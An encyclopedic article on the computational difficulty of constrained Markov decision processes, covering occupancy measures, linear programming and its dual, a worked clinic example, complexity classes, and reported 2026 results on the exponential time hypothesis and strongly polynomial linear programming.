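# Tractability of safety and fairness constraints in constrained Markov decision processes

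## Constrained decision problems and how their difficulty is measured

A constrained Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of choices under uncertainty, collecting reward over time while keeping certain costs within limits. It extends the Markov decision process (MDP), which operations researchers developed in the 1950s and which now underlies much of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and feedback. The constraints are useful when maximising reward alone could lead to unsafe or unfair behaviour. For example, a delivery robot should be quick but seldom brush against people, and a hospital should do as much good as it can without neglecting one group of its patients.

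Limiting an agent's behaviour can also make its best course of action harder to compute. Some limits add little difficulty, but for others that may look no stricter, no known method is fast on every case, and most researchers doubt that one exists. The difficulty depends mostly on the form of the limit and much less on how tight it is. Making this precise requires a way to describe what an agent does over time and a scale for computational difficulty.

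### States, policies, costs and budgets

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that state $s'$ comes next. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A distribution $\beta$ gives the probability of starting in each state.

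A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy specifies one action in each situation, while a randomised policy assigns each action $a$ in state $s$ a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. Many policies depend only on the current state, but others, such as "treat every second patient", use the whole history.

When the process has no fixed end, total reward can be infinite, so the usual remedy is to discount. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gives a reward $t$ steps ahead the weight $\gamma^t$; with $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. The value of a policy is then

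$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to one, so $(1-\gamma)J(\pi)$ is a weighted average of the reward per step, which is easier to interpret than the raw sum.

A constrained MDP adds one or more costs $c_i(s,a)$, each with a budget $d_i$, and allows only policies whose average discounted cost, on the same scale, is at most $d_i$. A lower bound on a desirable quantity can be written the same way, as an upper bound on its negative. The average is taken over all possible runs, so a single run may still exceed the budget. Requiring every run to stay within the budget is a different and often harder constraint.

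Constraints also change what an optimal policy looks like. An unconstrained MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) points out that the best policy under constraints may have to randomise. Unlike in the unconstrained case, it may also depend on where the process starts.

### Occupancy measures

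Value is an awkward function of the policy. A different action in one state alters how often every other state comes up, so the effects multiply instead of adding. The standard way round this is to describe a policy by the share of time it spends on each pair of state and action. In the normalised form that *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) uses, the occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ is

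$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

These numbers are non-negative and add up to one. The average reward is the weighted sum $(1-\gamma)J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, and each average cost is a sum with the same weights.

Not every table of shares comes from a policy, because an agent cannot spend time in a state without getting there. The flow constraints express this. For every state $s$,

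$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\beta(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a'),$$

together with $\rho(s,a)\ge 0$. On the left stands the total time in $s$. On the right stand the two ways of being there: starting in $s$, or arriving from some other pair (or from $s$ itself) one step earlier. All of these conditions are linear in $\rho$.

Going back from shares to a policy takes one division per action:

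$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')}.$$

If a state's total is zero, the policy never reaches that state and, as *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes, can take any action there. The resulting policy reproduces exactly the shares it came from. The proof fixes $\pi$ and treats the state totals as unknowns. The flow constraints then give one linear equation per state, and this system has a single solution because $\gamma$ is below 1. The totals of $\rho$ and those of the policy's own occupancy measure both solve the system, so they are equal.

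The flow constraints hold for every policy, including those that remember the whole past, because every visit to a state is either the start of the process or follows an earlier state and action, however the agent chose that action. Dividing the occupancy of each state-action pair by the total occupancy of its state therefore turns any policy with memory into a memoryless, possibly randomised one with the same occupancy measure, and so the same average reward and costs. As long as every limit concerns discounted averages, policies with memory can do no better than memoryless ones.

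Other time horizons need only small changes. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) replaces the discounted share of time with the long-run average share. For a process that stops after a fixed number of steps, *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) uses a separate table of shares for each step and links each table to the previous one with linear equations.

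### A clinic with two groups of patients

Suppose one patient arrives at a clinic each day, from group A or group B with probability 1/2 each, regardless of the clinic's past decisions. The clinic either treats the patient or defers. Treating a patient from A yields a benefit of 1.0, treating one from B yields 0.6, and deferring yields 0. The clinic may treat patients on at most half of all days.

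The state is the group of today's patient, so there are two states and two actions. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities with which the clinic treats a patient of each group. The occupancy measure is:

| Today's patient | Treat | Defer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | $p_A/2$ | $(1-p_A)/2$ | $1/2$ |
| Group B | $p_B/2$ | $(1-p_B)/2$ | $1/2$ |

The flow constraints reduce to the requirement in the last column that each row add up to one half. This makes the clinic simpler than most MDPs. If deferred patients came back the next day, the row totals would depend on the policy. Because the row totals are fixed here, the discounted share of treatment days equals the long-run share for any policy that depends only on today's patient, so the discount factor doesn't affect that share.

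The clinic treats someone from A on a share $x=p_A/2$ of days and someone from B on a share $y=p_B/2$. The average benefit per day is $x+0.6y$, and the budget is $x+y\le 1/2$. Treating everybody gives $x=y=1/2$ and a benefit of 0.8, but exceeds the budget because it uses every day. Tossing a fair coin for each patient gives $x=y=1/4$, which just meets the budget, and a benefit of 0.4. Treating all of A and none of B also meets the budget and gives a benefit of 0.5. No policy within the budget can do better, since each treatment day gives a benefit of at most 1.0 and only half the days are available.

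The clinic therefore maximises benefit by never treating anyone from group B. Neither the reward nor the budget rules this out, so preventing it requires a further constraint. For example, a manager who chooses the shares $x=0.4$ and $y=0.1$ would treat patients from A with probability $0.4/0.5=0.8$ and patients from B with probability $0.1/0.5=0.2$. The benefit then falls to 0.46.

### A scale for difficulty

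Complexity theorists measure a problem's difficulty by how the number of operations needed to solve it grows with the length of the input. They count operations rather than seconds because running time depends on the machine. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates the idea with a salad bar. If each ingredient has its own taste score, a diner can check each one once and take everything above some threshold, so a thousand ingredients take a thousand checks. If tastes interact, for example because sun-dried tomato ruins pineapple, the obvious method is to consider every possible salad. Thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 salads, which would take about 34 years to consider at one per second, and each further ingredient doubles the number.

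The walk along the bar takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of operations is at most some fixed power of the input's length. Trying every salad takes exponential time. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, such as whether any ingredient scores above 5.

The length of the input depends on the problem's encoding, which is how the problem is written down. A clinic that records thirty yes-or-no facts about each patient has about a billion possible patient states. A table listing every state is far longer than a form with thirty boxes, so the same algorithm can take time polynomial in the length of the table but exponential in the length of the form.

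A polynomial-time algorithm is strongly polynomial if the number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. For example, adding up a hundred invoices takes ninety-nine additions, whether the amounts have two digits or twenty. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers lacks this property because longer numbers need more rounds of division, even though the input is always two numbers. The distinction matters for linear programming, the standard tool for constrained MDPs with linear limits.

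NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can verify in polynomial time. In the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A program can verify a list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is much faster than trying all groups of 300.

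A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. One example is colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbours match. Someone with a fast program for this could translate any other problem in NP into a map, colour the map, and read off the answer. Fortnow counts tens of thousands of problems that translate into each other in this way, so either all of them have fast methods or none does.

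All these labels describe the worst case, meaning the hardest input of each length. If a social network consists of separate villages of fifty people, a program can establish almost at once that it contains no group of 300 mutual friends. The problem keeps its label because no such shortcut is known for more tangled networks. An NP-hard planning problem may likewise be easy on the cases a particular clinic encounters.

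Two larger classes arise in problems with rules and in problems with compactly written models. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game of at most a hundred moves. A program can explore the lines of play one after another and reuse the same memory, but there may be astronomically many lines. The class of exponential-time problems is at least as large as PSPACE. Chess on boards of any size, without a limit on the number of moves, is among its hardest problems, and mathematicians have proved unconditionally that no polynomial-time method can solve it. Each class contains the one before it, from P through NP and PSPACE to exponential time. Theorists know that P and exponential time differ, but not yet at which of the steps between them the classes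 grow.

Two tasks for a constrained MDP can be placed on this scale. Checking means deciding whether a given policy meets a constraint, and optimising means finding the best policy that does. For the clinic policy that always treats A and treats B with probability 0.1, checking takes one addition, $0.5+0.05=0.55$, which is over budget. If the clinic instead has thirty groups and must choose a fixed answer, treat or defer, for each, checking one plan still takes only a short sum, but there are over a billion plans to choose from. Whether the best plan can be found without trying them all depends on the form of the constraint. To compare optimising with the yes-or-no problems in NP, theorists add a threshold and ask whether some policy meets the budget and earns at least a given value.

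### What a hardness result means at the end of 2026

An NP-hardness result rules out a polynomial-time method only if P ≠ NP, which remains unproven. In the December post, Fortnow calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. Proving that P ≠ NP would require showing that every possible efficient algorithm fails. Fortnow sees no good approach to this and expects none to succeed soon, "by man or machine". That forecast deserves less weight than Fortnow's account of the problem's current state, because a month earlier, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow admitted to having given up predicting what AI will prove next. Even a proof that P = NP might not help with planning, since a polynomial-time algorithm could still be too slow to use.

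Until October 2026, researchers commonly took NP-hardness to imply more than its definition does. Stenseke's primer, for instance, describes the running time of problems outside P as growing exponentially or faster. But many functions, such as $2^{\sqrt{n}}$, grow faster than any polynomial and slower than exponentially. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi put forward in 1999, was the further assumption used to rule out such running times for 3-SAT. This is the problem of setting $n$ on/off switches to satisfy a list of rules, each mentioning at most three switches ("switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 3 is on"). Trying every setting takes $2^n$ attempts. The hypothesis was that every algorithm takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed $c>0$.

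The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm for 3-SAT. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that it runs in time $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, up to a polynomial factor. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$. Anthropic published its own refutation the next day. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal model found the core of the method without human input. Both companies have versions of their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a self-contained 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

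Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one form of OpenAI's method with an example small enough to do by hand. The example has three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. Both rules use switch 2. If they had no switch in common, one could count the good settings for each rule separately and multiply, which takes far less computation on large puzzles. The method therefore uses a dial $T$ to gradually replace switch 2 with switch 3 in the second rule, and the count becomes $5-2T$. At $T=1$ the second rule contains only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two independent parts and the count is $3\times 1=3$. The slope there is $-2$, so going back one unit along the line to $T=0$ gives 5, the count for the original puzzle. On large inputs, most of the computation goes into finding slopes,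 and the hard part of the proof is keeping both that computation and the size of the separate parts small at the same time.

An NP-hard planning problem still has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, but a proof of NP-hardness is no longer a reason to presume that the problem needs fully exponential time. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to a slightly weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which in its 3-SAT form rules out running times of $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for every fixed $\varepsilon>0$. The new algorithms are not that fast, so the hypothesis still stands. Under it, many of the old lower bounds survive with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent.

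The strength of the lower bound depends on how large a planning problem the translation from 3-SAT produces. If a proof turns a formula of size $s$ into a planning problem of size about $s$, the hypothesis rules out any method that takes $2^{L^{0.99}}$ steps on inputs of length $L$. If the planning problem has size about $s^2$, the excluded time drops to about $2^{L^{0.49}}$. Knowing only that a problem is NP-hard is not enough to determine which bound applies.

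The new algorithms also do not carry over automatically to other NP-hard problems. Fortnow's October post names two examples, the travelling salesman problem and Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up exactly to a target. Translating either into 3-SAT adds too many variables for the new method to help, and their best known algorithms still take roughly $2^n$ and $2^{n/2}$ steps, respectively. Subset Sum is more relevant here because a budget that an agent spends in indivisible amounts has much the same structure.

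The refutation changes nothing for practical computation so far, because the algorithm simply tries all the settings on any input that fits in a computer's memory. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Szeider used OpenAI's own parameters to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm does anything else. The version that attains the announced running time needs at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses (switches and rules), a number with more than 39,000 decimal digits. The version in the main text needs $2^{10^{10}}$ variables.

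Better engineering will not easily close that gap. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) computed the formula size at which the proved running time of Anthropic's method becomes better than that of the best earlier algorithms. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, improvements to the construction lowered this crossover from about $2^{33858}$ clauses to about $2^{420}$, still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Majdoddin also showed, under a simplified cost model, that no algorithm with the same grid-like plan can offer a gain on general 3-SAT with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables. In the November post, Fortnow predicts that no descendant of these algorithms will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique behind the satisfiability solvers that engineers use every day. Those solvers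 can take exponential time in the worst case but finish quickly on many industrial problems.

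## Linear constraints and linear programming

Budgets on average costs are among the constraints that are easy to handle computationally. The average reward, the average costs and the flow constraints are all linear in the occupancy measure, so finding the best policy within such budgets is a linear programme, which maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities. Polynomial-time algorithms can solve linear programmes, even with thousands of constraints.

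### From a policy to a linear programme

The standard source for this construction is Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Altman first characterises the occupancy measures that policies can achieve and then rewrites the control problem as a linear programme over them. The unknowns are the numbers $\rho(s,a)$, one for each pair of state and action. The objective is the average reward:

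$$\max_{\rho}\ \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

The flow constraints, one equation for each state together with $\rho(s,a)\ge 0$, ensure that the answer describes some policy. Adding the equations over all states gives $\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)=1$, so the programme needs no separate rule that the shares add up to one. Each of the $K$ budgets then contributes one inequality:

$$\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c_i(s,a)\le d_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,K.$$

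A problem with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions therefore has $|S|\,|A|$ unknowns, $|S|$ equations and $K$ budget inequalities. Dividing each entry of the best $\rho$ by the total for its state gives the policy.

Every policy with memory has the same occupancy measure as some memoryless policy, so the resulting policy is optimal among all policies. For the same reason, if the programme has no solution, no policy can meet the budgets, with or without memory.

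The linear programming formulation requires all the rewards and costs to have the same discount factor. A policy has a different occupancy measure for each discount factor, and requiring these measures to come from the same policy is not a linear constraint. Csaba Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) cites a 2000 theorem by Eugene Feinberg that even deciding whether the constraints can be met is NP-hard when there are $m$ states and $2m-1$ constraints with distinct discount factors.

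### At most one randomised state per budget

The occupancy measures that satisfy the flow constraints form a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a polygon but usually in many more dimensions. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, identify its corners as exactly the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. A linear objective always reaches its maximum at some corner, which is why an MDP without budgets has a deterministic optimal policy. A budget cuts off part of the polytope and creates new corners along the cut.

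In the clinic, the polytope is a square whose axes are the treatment shares $x$ for group A and $y$ for group B. Its corners are the four deterministic policies: treat nobody at $(0,0)$, only A at $(0.5,0)$, only B at $(0,0.5)$, and everybody at $(0.5,0.5)$. With a capacity of 0.5, the line $x+y=0.5$ passes through the "only A" corner, so the best policy is deterministic and yields 0.50 per day.

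If the capacity falls to 0.4, three of the four corners violate the constraint, and the only feasible deterministic policy is to treat nobody, which has no benefit. The new constraint creates two corners, $(0.4,0)$ and $(0,0.4)$. The first is better, with a benefit of 0.40, and the clinic reaches it by treating patients from A with probability $0.4/0.5=0.8$. The clinic therefore loses a fifth of its benefit when its capacity falls by a fifth, but it would lose all of it if it were not allowed to randomise. Finding the best deterministic policy is also NP-hard in general.

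A counting argument bounds the amount of randomisation. At a corner of a linear programme, the number of positive unknowns is at most the number of equations and inequalities, not counting the conditions $\rho\ge0$, so here at most $|S|+K$ entries are positive. If the policy reaches every state, each state needs at least one positive entry, so at most $K$ others remain. The policy therefore uses more than one action in at most $K$ states. States that the policy never reaches don't change this bound, because they have no positive entries and their flow equations reduce to $0=0$.

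Feinberg and Shwartz's *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves this bound for discounted problems, including those with countably infinite state spaces. *Ergodic control of Markov chains with constraints* (1994) gives the corresponding bound for long-run averages. An agent with three budget constraints and a million states therefore needs to randomise in at most three states.

The optimum is also a mixture of at most $K+1$ deterministic policies. Denardo and colleagues showed that these policies can be ordered so that each differs from the next in a single state. At capacity 0.4, the clinic's optimum puts weight 0.8 on "only A" and 0.2 on "nobody".

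The clinic can carry out such a mixture by making a random choice for each patient from A, or by choosing a policy at random on the first day and following it forever. Both methods have the same occupancy measure, so they satisfy the same budget on average and are equivalent in the linear programme. But with the single choice, there is a probability of 0.8 that the clinic treats patients on half of all days, permanently over its capacity, and a probability of 0.2 that it never treats anyone.

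Feinberg and Shwartz also proved that some optimal policy becomes deterministic after a finite time and randomises at most $K$ times before then. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, the clinic could treat everyone from A for fifteen days, treat a patient from A on the sixteenth with probability 0.286, and then close for good. The discounted share of treatment days is 0.4 and the discounted benefit is 0.40, so this plan is optimal, as is treating four-fifths of group A every day. A manager who wants the clinic to stay open should define the budget and the benefit as long-run averages.

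### A price for each budget

Every linear programme has a dual, a second linear programme with the same optimal value. The dual of a constrained MDP has a price $\lambda_i\ge 0$ for each budget. To derive it, deduct the price of each cost from the reward and credit the agent with the price of its whole allowance:

$$L(\rho,\lambda)=\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\Big(r(s,a)-\sum_i\lambda_i c_i(s,a)\Big)+\sum_i\lambda_i d_i.$$

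If $\rho$ stays within the budgets, the allowance is worth at least as much as the costs, so $L(\rho,\lambda)$ is at least the true reward. Maximising $L$ over all policies, including those over budget, therefore gives an upper limit on what any permitted policy can earn. The dual looks for the prices that make this upper limit as low as possible:

$$\min_{V,\ \lambda\ge 0}\ (1-\gamma)\sum_s\beta(s)V(s)+\sum_i\lambda_i d_i$$

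subject, for every state $s$ and action $a$, to

$$V(s)\ \ge\ r(s,a)-\sum_i\lambda_i c_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

At the optimum of the dual linear program, $V(s)$ is the maximum expected reward, net of the penalties set by the constraint multipliers, from state $s$ onwards, at least for states the agent can reach. If any policy satisfies the constraints, the dual's minimum value equals the maximum expected reward among policies that satisfy them.

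For the clinic at capacity 0.4, the optimal multiplier on the capacity constraint is 1.0 per treatment day. Treating a patient from A then contributes $1.0-1.0=0$, treating a patient from B contributes $0.6-1.0=-0.4$, and the capacity term adds $1.0\times0.4=0.4$. So no policy within capacity can achieve a reward above 0.4, and treating four-fifths of group A achieves exactly 0.4.

The price also measures how much a little more capacity would be worth.

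| Capacity | Probability of treating A | Probability of treating B | Benefit per day | Price of a treatment day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | anything from 0.6 to 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.6 |

When capacity is below 0.5, any extra goes to patients from A, and above 0.5 it goes to patients from B. At exactly 0.5, a small loss of capacity lowers the optimal value by 1.0 per treatment day, while a small gain raises it by 0.6 per treatment day, so any value between 0.6 and 1.0 is correct for the capacity constraint's dual variable.

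When the Lagrange multipliers are fixed, the constrained problem becomes an ordinary MDP with an adjusted reward. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that any existing method for unconstrained problems can then optimise the policy. A designer might hope to compute the right multipliers once, build them into the reward and no longer handle the constraint limits separately.

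The clinic example shows why this can fail. When the Lagrange multiplier on capacity is 1.0, treating a patient from A has zero net value, so every probability of treating A is equally good. The optimal choices include 0.8, but also 0, which wastes the whole capacity, and 1, which exceeds it. At a multiplier of 1.01 the clinic treats nobody, and at 0.99 it treats all of A, so no multiplier makes 0.8 the only optimal choice.

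Szepesvári explains that, in general, fixing the Lagrange multipliers gives an unconstrained problem with a deterministic solution. If every deterministic policy is worse than the constrained optimum, that solution cannot be optimal for the constrained problem, even with the correct multipliers. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves with equal probability, every strategy wins equally often on average, so a player has no reason to randomise unless the opponent can respond.

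*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from robotics. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can return or stay. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem, since the robot then spends a third of its time in each place. Suppose the designer replaces the constraints with rewards, giving the robot one point per step at the base and a fixed number of points per step in each region. The desired policy is optimal only if both regions are also worth one point per step. But then the robot earns the same reward whatever it does, so staying in one region forever is also optimal.

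When the model is known, one can solve the linear programme for $\rho$ directly. With a single budget, one can also solve the Lagrangian relaxation, take two optimal policies, one under budget and one over, and mix their occupancy measures so that the average cost equals the budget. Learning algorithms that don't know the model usually keep adjusting the Lagrange multiplier instead. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the multiplier tends to rise while the agent is over budget and fall otherwise.

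### A best plan that stops being best

Planning algorithms for ordinary MDPs rely on Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the agent has reached, regardless of how it got there. Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that this principle can fail under constraints on expected frequencies, even when the optimal policy is unique. This happens in multichain problems, where the process can end up in one of several separate groups of states and never leave it.

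A variant of the clinic has this property. A coin toss sends a doctor permanently to one of two towns, each with one patient a day. Patients in the first town all belong to group A, and patients in the second all belong to group B. The doctor may treat patients on at most half of all days, averaged over the toss. The best plan is to treat everybody in the first town and nobody in the second, which gives an expected benefit of 0.5 per day.

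Suppose the toss sends the doctor to the second town. Under a new plan made there, with the same limit of half of all days, the doctor would treat every second patient and gain 0.3 per day. Under the original plan, the doctor treats nobody, because that plan uses the whole allowance in the first town, where the doctor will now never work. Had the toss gone the other way, the doctor would treat patients in the first town on twice as many days as the limit allows. The original plan therefore meets the limit only on average over the two outcomes of the toss.

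Haviv also found that constraints on each sample path, or individual run, avoid the problem. The doctor would then treat half the patients in whichever town the coin selected. The expected benefit falls to 0.4, but the plan is still optimal after the toss. A penalty on each treatment day also restores the principle, because the penalized problem is an ordinary MDP. At 0.8 per day, the best plan in either town is to treat everyone from A and nobody from B. But if the doctor ends up in the first town, the penalty doesn't keep the number of treatment days within the limit.

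### Which safety limits are linear

A limit fits into the linear programme if it is equivalent to a bound on a weighted sum of occupancies, with weights that don't depend on the policy. Limits on expected cost have this form, whether the cost is fuel, money or injuries. So do limits on the discounted share of time in unsafe states, where the cost is 1 in every unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. The robot's minimum time in each region has the same form, but uses long-run shares. Minimum shares of treatment for each group are also linear. Demographic parity, which caps the gap between the groups' treatment rates, is linear in the clinic example only because the clinic's decisions don't affect how often each group turns up.

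A linear constraint does not necessarily keep an agent safe. With a discount factor of 0.9, all the steps from 44 onwards together carry less than 1% of the total weight. A 1% cap on discounted time in unsafe states therefore lets an agent enter one at step 44 and stay there forever. A cap of exactly zero is much stronger, because a non-negative cost can average zero only if the probability of ever incurring it is zero.

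Some problems impose infinitely many constraints. *Semi-Infinitely Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a ship that must take a short route while keeping its cumulative pollution below a local threshold at every point of a region. Another example is an underwater drone whose energy use must stay within its battery's capacity for every possible combination of salinity, temperature and current. Each constraint is linear in the occupancy measure, but there is a continuum of them. The resulting model is called a semi-infinitely constrained MDP because it has finitely many unknowns and infinitely many constraints.

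Zhang and colleagues' method first solves the ordinary linear programme with the pollution limit imposed at a single point. It then searches the region for the place where the resulting plan exceeds the threshold by the most, adds the constraint for that place, and solves again. It stops when the worst excess is within a set tolerance. They argue that the obvious alternative, imposing the limit only at the points of a grid, is very inefficient because it ignores that pollution varies continuously across the region.

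Their bound on the number of rounds grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^m$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance and $m$ is the number of coordinates that identify a constraint. For points on the surface of the sea, $m=2$, so dividing the tolerance by ten multiplies the bound by 100. If the threshold also varies with time, $m=3$ and the factor is 1,000. Finding the worst violation can also be hard. Zhang and colleagues use standard optimisation methods if the costs vary smoothly and have a suitable shape, and random search otherwise. They note that no all-purpose solver exists for such programmes.

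With infinitely many states, the linear programme has infinitely many unknowns. Altman's *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* (1994) showed that policies based on the current state remain optimal for discounted problems with countably many states, and developed finite approximations for computing them.

### The cost of solving the programme

Engineers have solved linear programmes since the 1940s with George Dantzig's simplex method, which moves between corners of the polytope along its edges. It is fast in practice, but researchers found inputs on which its standard versions take exponentially many steps. In 1979, Leonid Khachiyan gave the first polynomial-time guarantee for linear programming by analysing the ellipsoid method. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that this guarantee is only weakly polynomial,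 meaning that the number of arithmetic operations may grow with the number of digits in the input. For a constrained MDP, those are the digits of the transition probabilities, rewards, costs, budgets and discount factor.

In 2011, Yinyu Ye proved that the simplex method with Dantzig's original rule is strongly polynomial for MDPs without budgets when the discount factor is fixed, which means that the bound on the number of arithmetic operations does not depend on the number of digits in the input. He proved the same for policy iteration, a standard planning method that repeatedly improves the action in each state. The bound on the number of steps grows roughly with $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 1,000 for 0.999.

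Ye's argument doesn't directly apply to problems with budgets. It requires every action that a deterministic policy uses to take up at least a certain share of the time, which is true if the process can start in any state. A budget can create corners without this property. For instance, with a capacity of 0.001, the clinic's best corner has a treatment share of only 0.001, and a smaller capacity would reduce that share further.

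*A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2023) covers another special case, programmes with at most two non-zero coefficients in each row or each column. These include MDPs with deterministic actions, because each unknown then appears in at most two flow equations, one for the state the agent leaves and one for the state it enters. Adding even one budget constraint can give an unknown a third coefficient, which can take the programme outside this special case.

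On 24 November 2026 OpenAI settled the general question with a strongly polynomial algorithm for all linear programmes, as Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, the algorithm is deterministic, key claims in the paper have computer-checked proofs in Lean, and the result answers the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of open problems in mathematics. A constrained MDP with linear limits can therefore be solved in strongly polynomial time for any number of budgets and any discount factor. The number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of states, actions and budgets.

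OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture on the same day. In 1957 Warren Hirsch had proposed that on a polytope with $n$ flat sides in $d$ dimensions, one can walk between any two corners along at most $n-d$ edges. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit by only about 5%. Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in $n$ and $d$ always suffices. OpenAI constructed polytopes for which no polynomial suffices. The textbook simplex method needs at least one step per edge, so no rule for choosing edges can make it run in polynomial time on every linear programme.

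The two results are compatible because a linear programming algorithm doesn't have to move along edges. In *A New Approach to Strongly Polynomial Linear Programming*, Bárász and Vempala had earlier proposed an approach that might be strongly polynomial even without short walks between corners.

An MDP without budgets has no such long walks. The corners of its polytope are deterministic policies, and changing the action in one state at a time leads from any of them to any other in at most $|S|$ steps. Budgets remove this guarantee, even in an MDP with a single state. The occupancy measure is then a list of action shares that add up to one, and budgets can restrict the set of such lists to any polytope, suitably scaled. With enough actions and budgets, the permitted policies of a one-state MDP can therefore form one of OpenAI's counterexamples.

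None of this is a reason for a planner to change software. Huiberts reports that the smallest counterexample in OpenAI's construction has about $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions. Real implementations of the simplex method also differ from the textbook version, for example by shifting the bounds slightly, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that versions with such shifts run in polynomial time. Making the running time independent of the number of digits also matters little in practice, because most software stores numbers with about sixteen significant digits. The size of the model is a much greater obstacle. If the clinic records thirty yes-or-no facts about each patient, its linear programme has more than two billion unknowns, and even a strongly polynomial algorithm has to handle all of them.

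## Nonlinear constraints: where convexity ends

A clinic's manager may want to change an existing treatment policy only gradually, and a robot's designer may want the robot to keep exploring a whole building. Neither constraint is a bound on a weighted sum of occupancies, so a linear programme can't express them. Computers can still solve both problems efficiently because the constraints are convex, meaning that any mixture of two allowed occupancy measures is also allowed. In general, optimisation becomes hard when a constraint is nonconvex, while nonlinearity alone adds little difficulty.

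When the objective is linear or concave, convex constraints ensure that a search taking small improving steps cannot get stuck at a policy that is only locally optimal. If a better allowed policy exists, every mixture of it and the current policy is also allowed, and even a slight shift towards the better policy improves the objective. Under mild technical conditions, standard algorithms solve convex programmes to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time. They cannot always return the exact optimum, which may be irrational even when all the inputs are rational.

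### Limits that survive mixing

A function $g$ is convex if, for any two occupancy measures and any weight $w$ between 0 and 1,

$$g\big((1-w)\rho_1+w\rho_2\big)\le(1-w)\,g(\rho_1)+w\,g(\rho_2).$$

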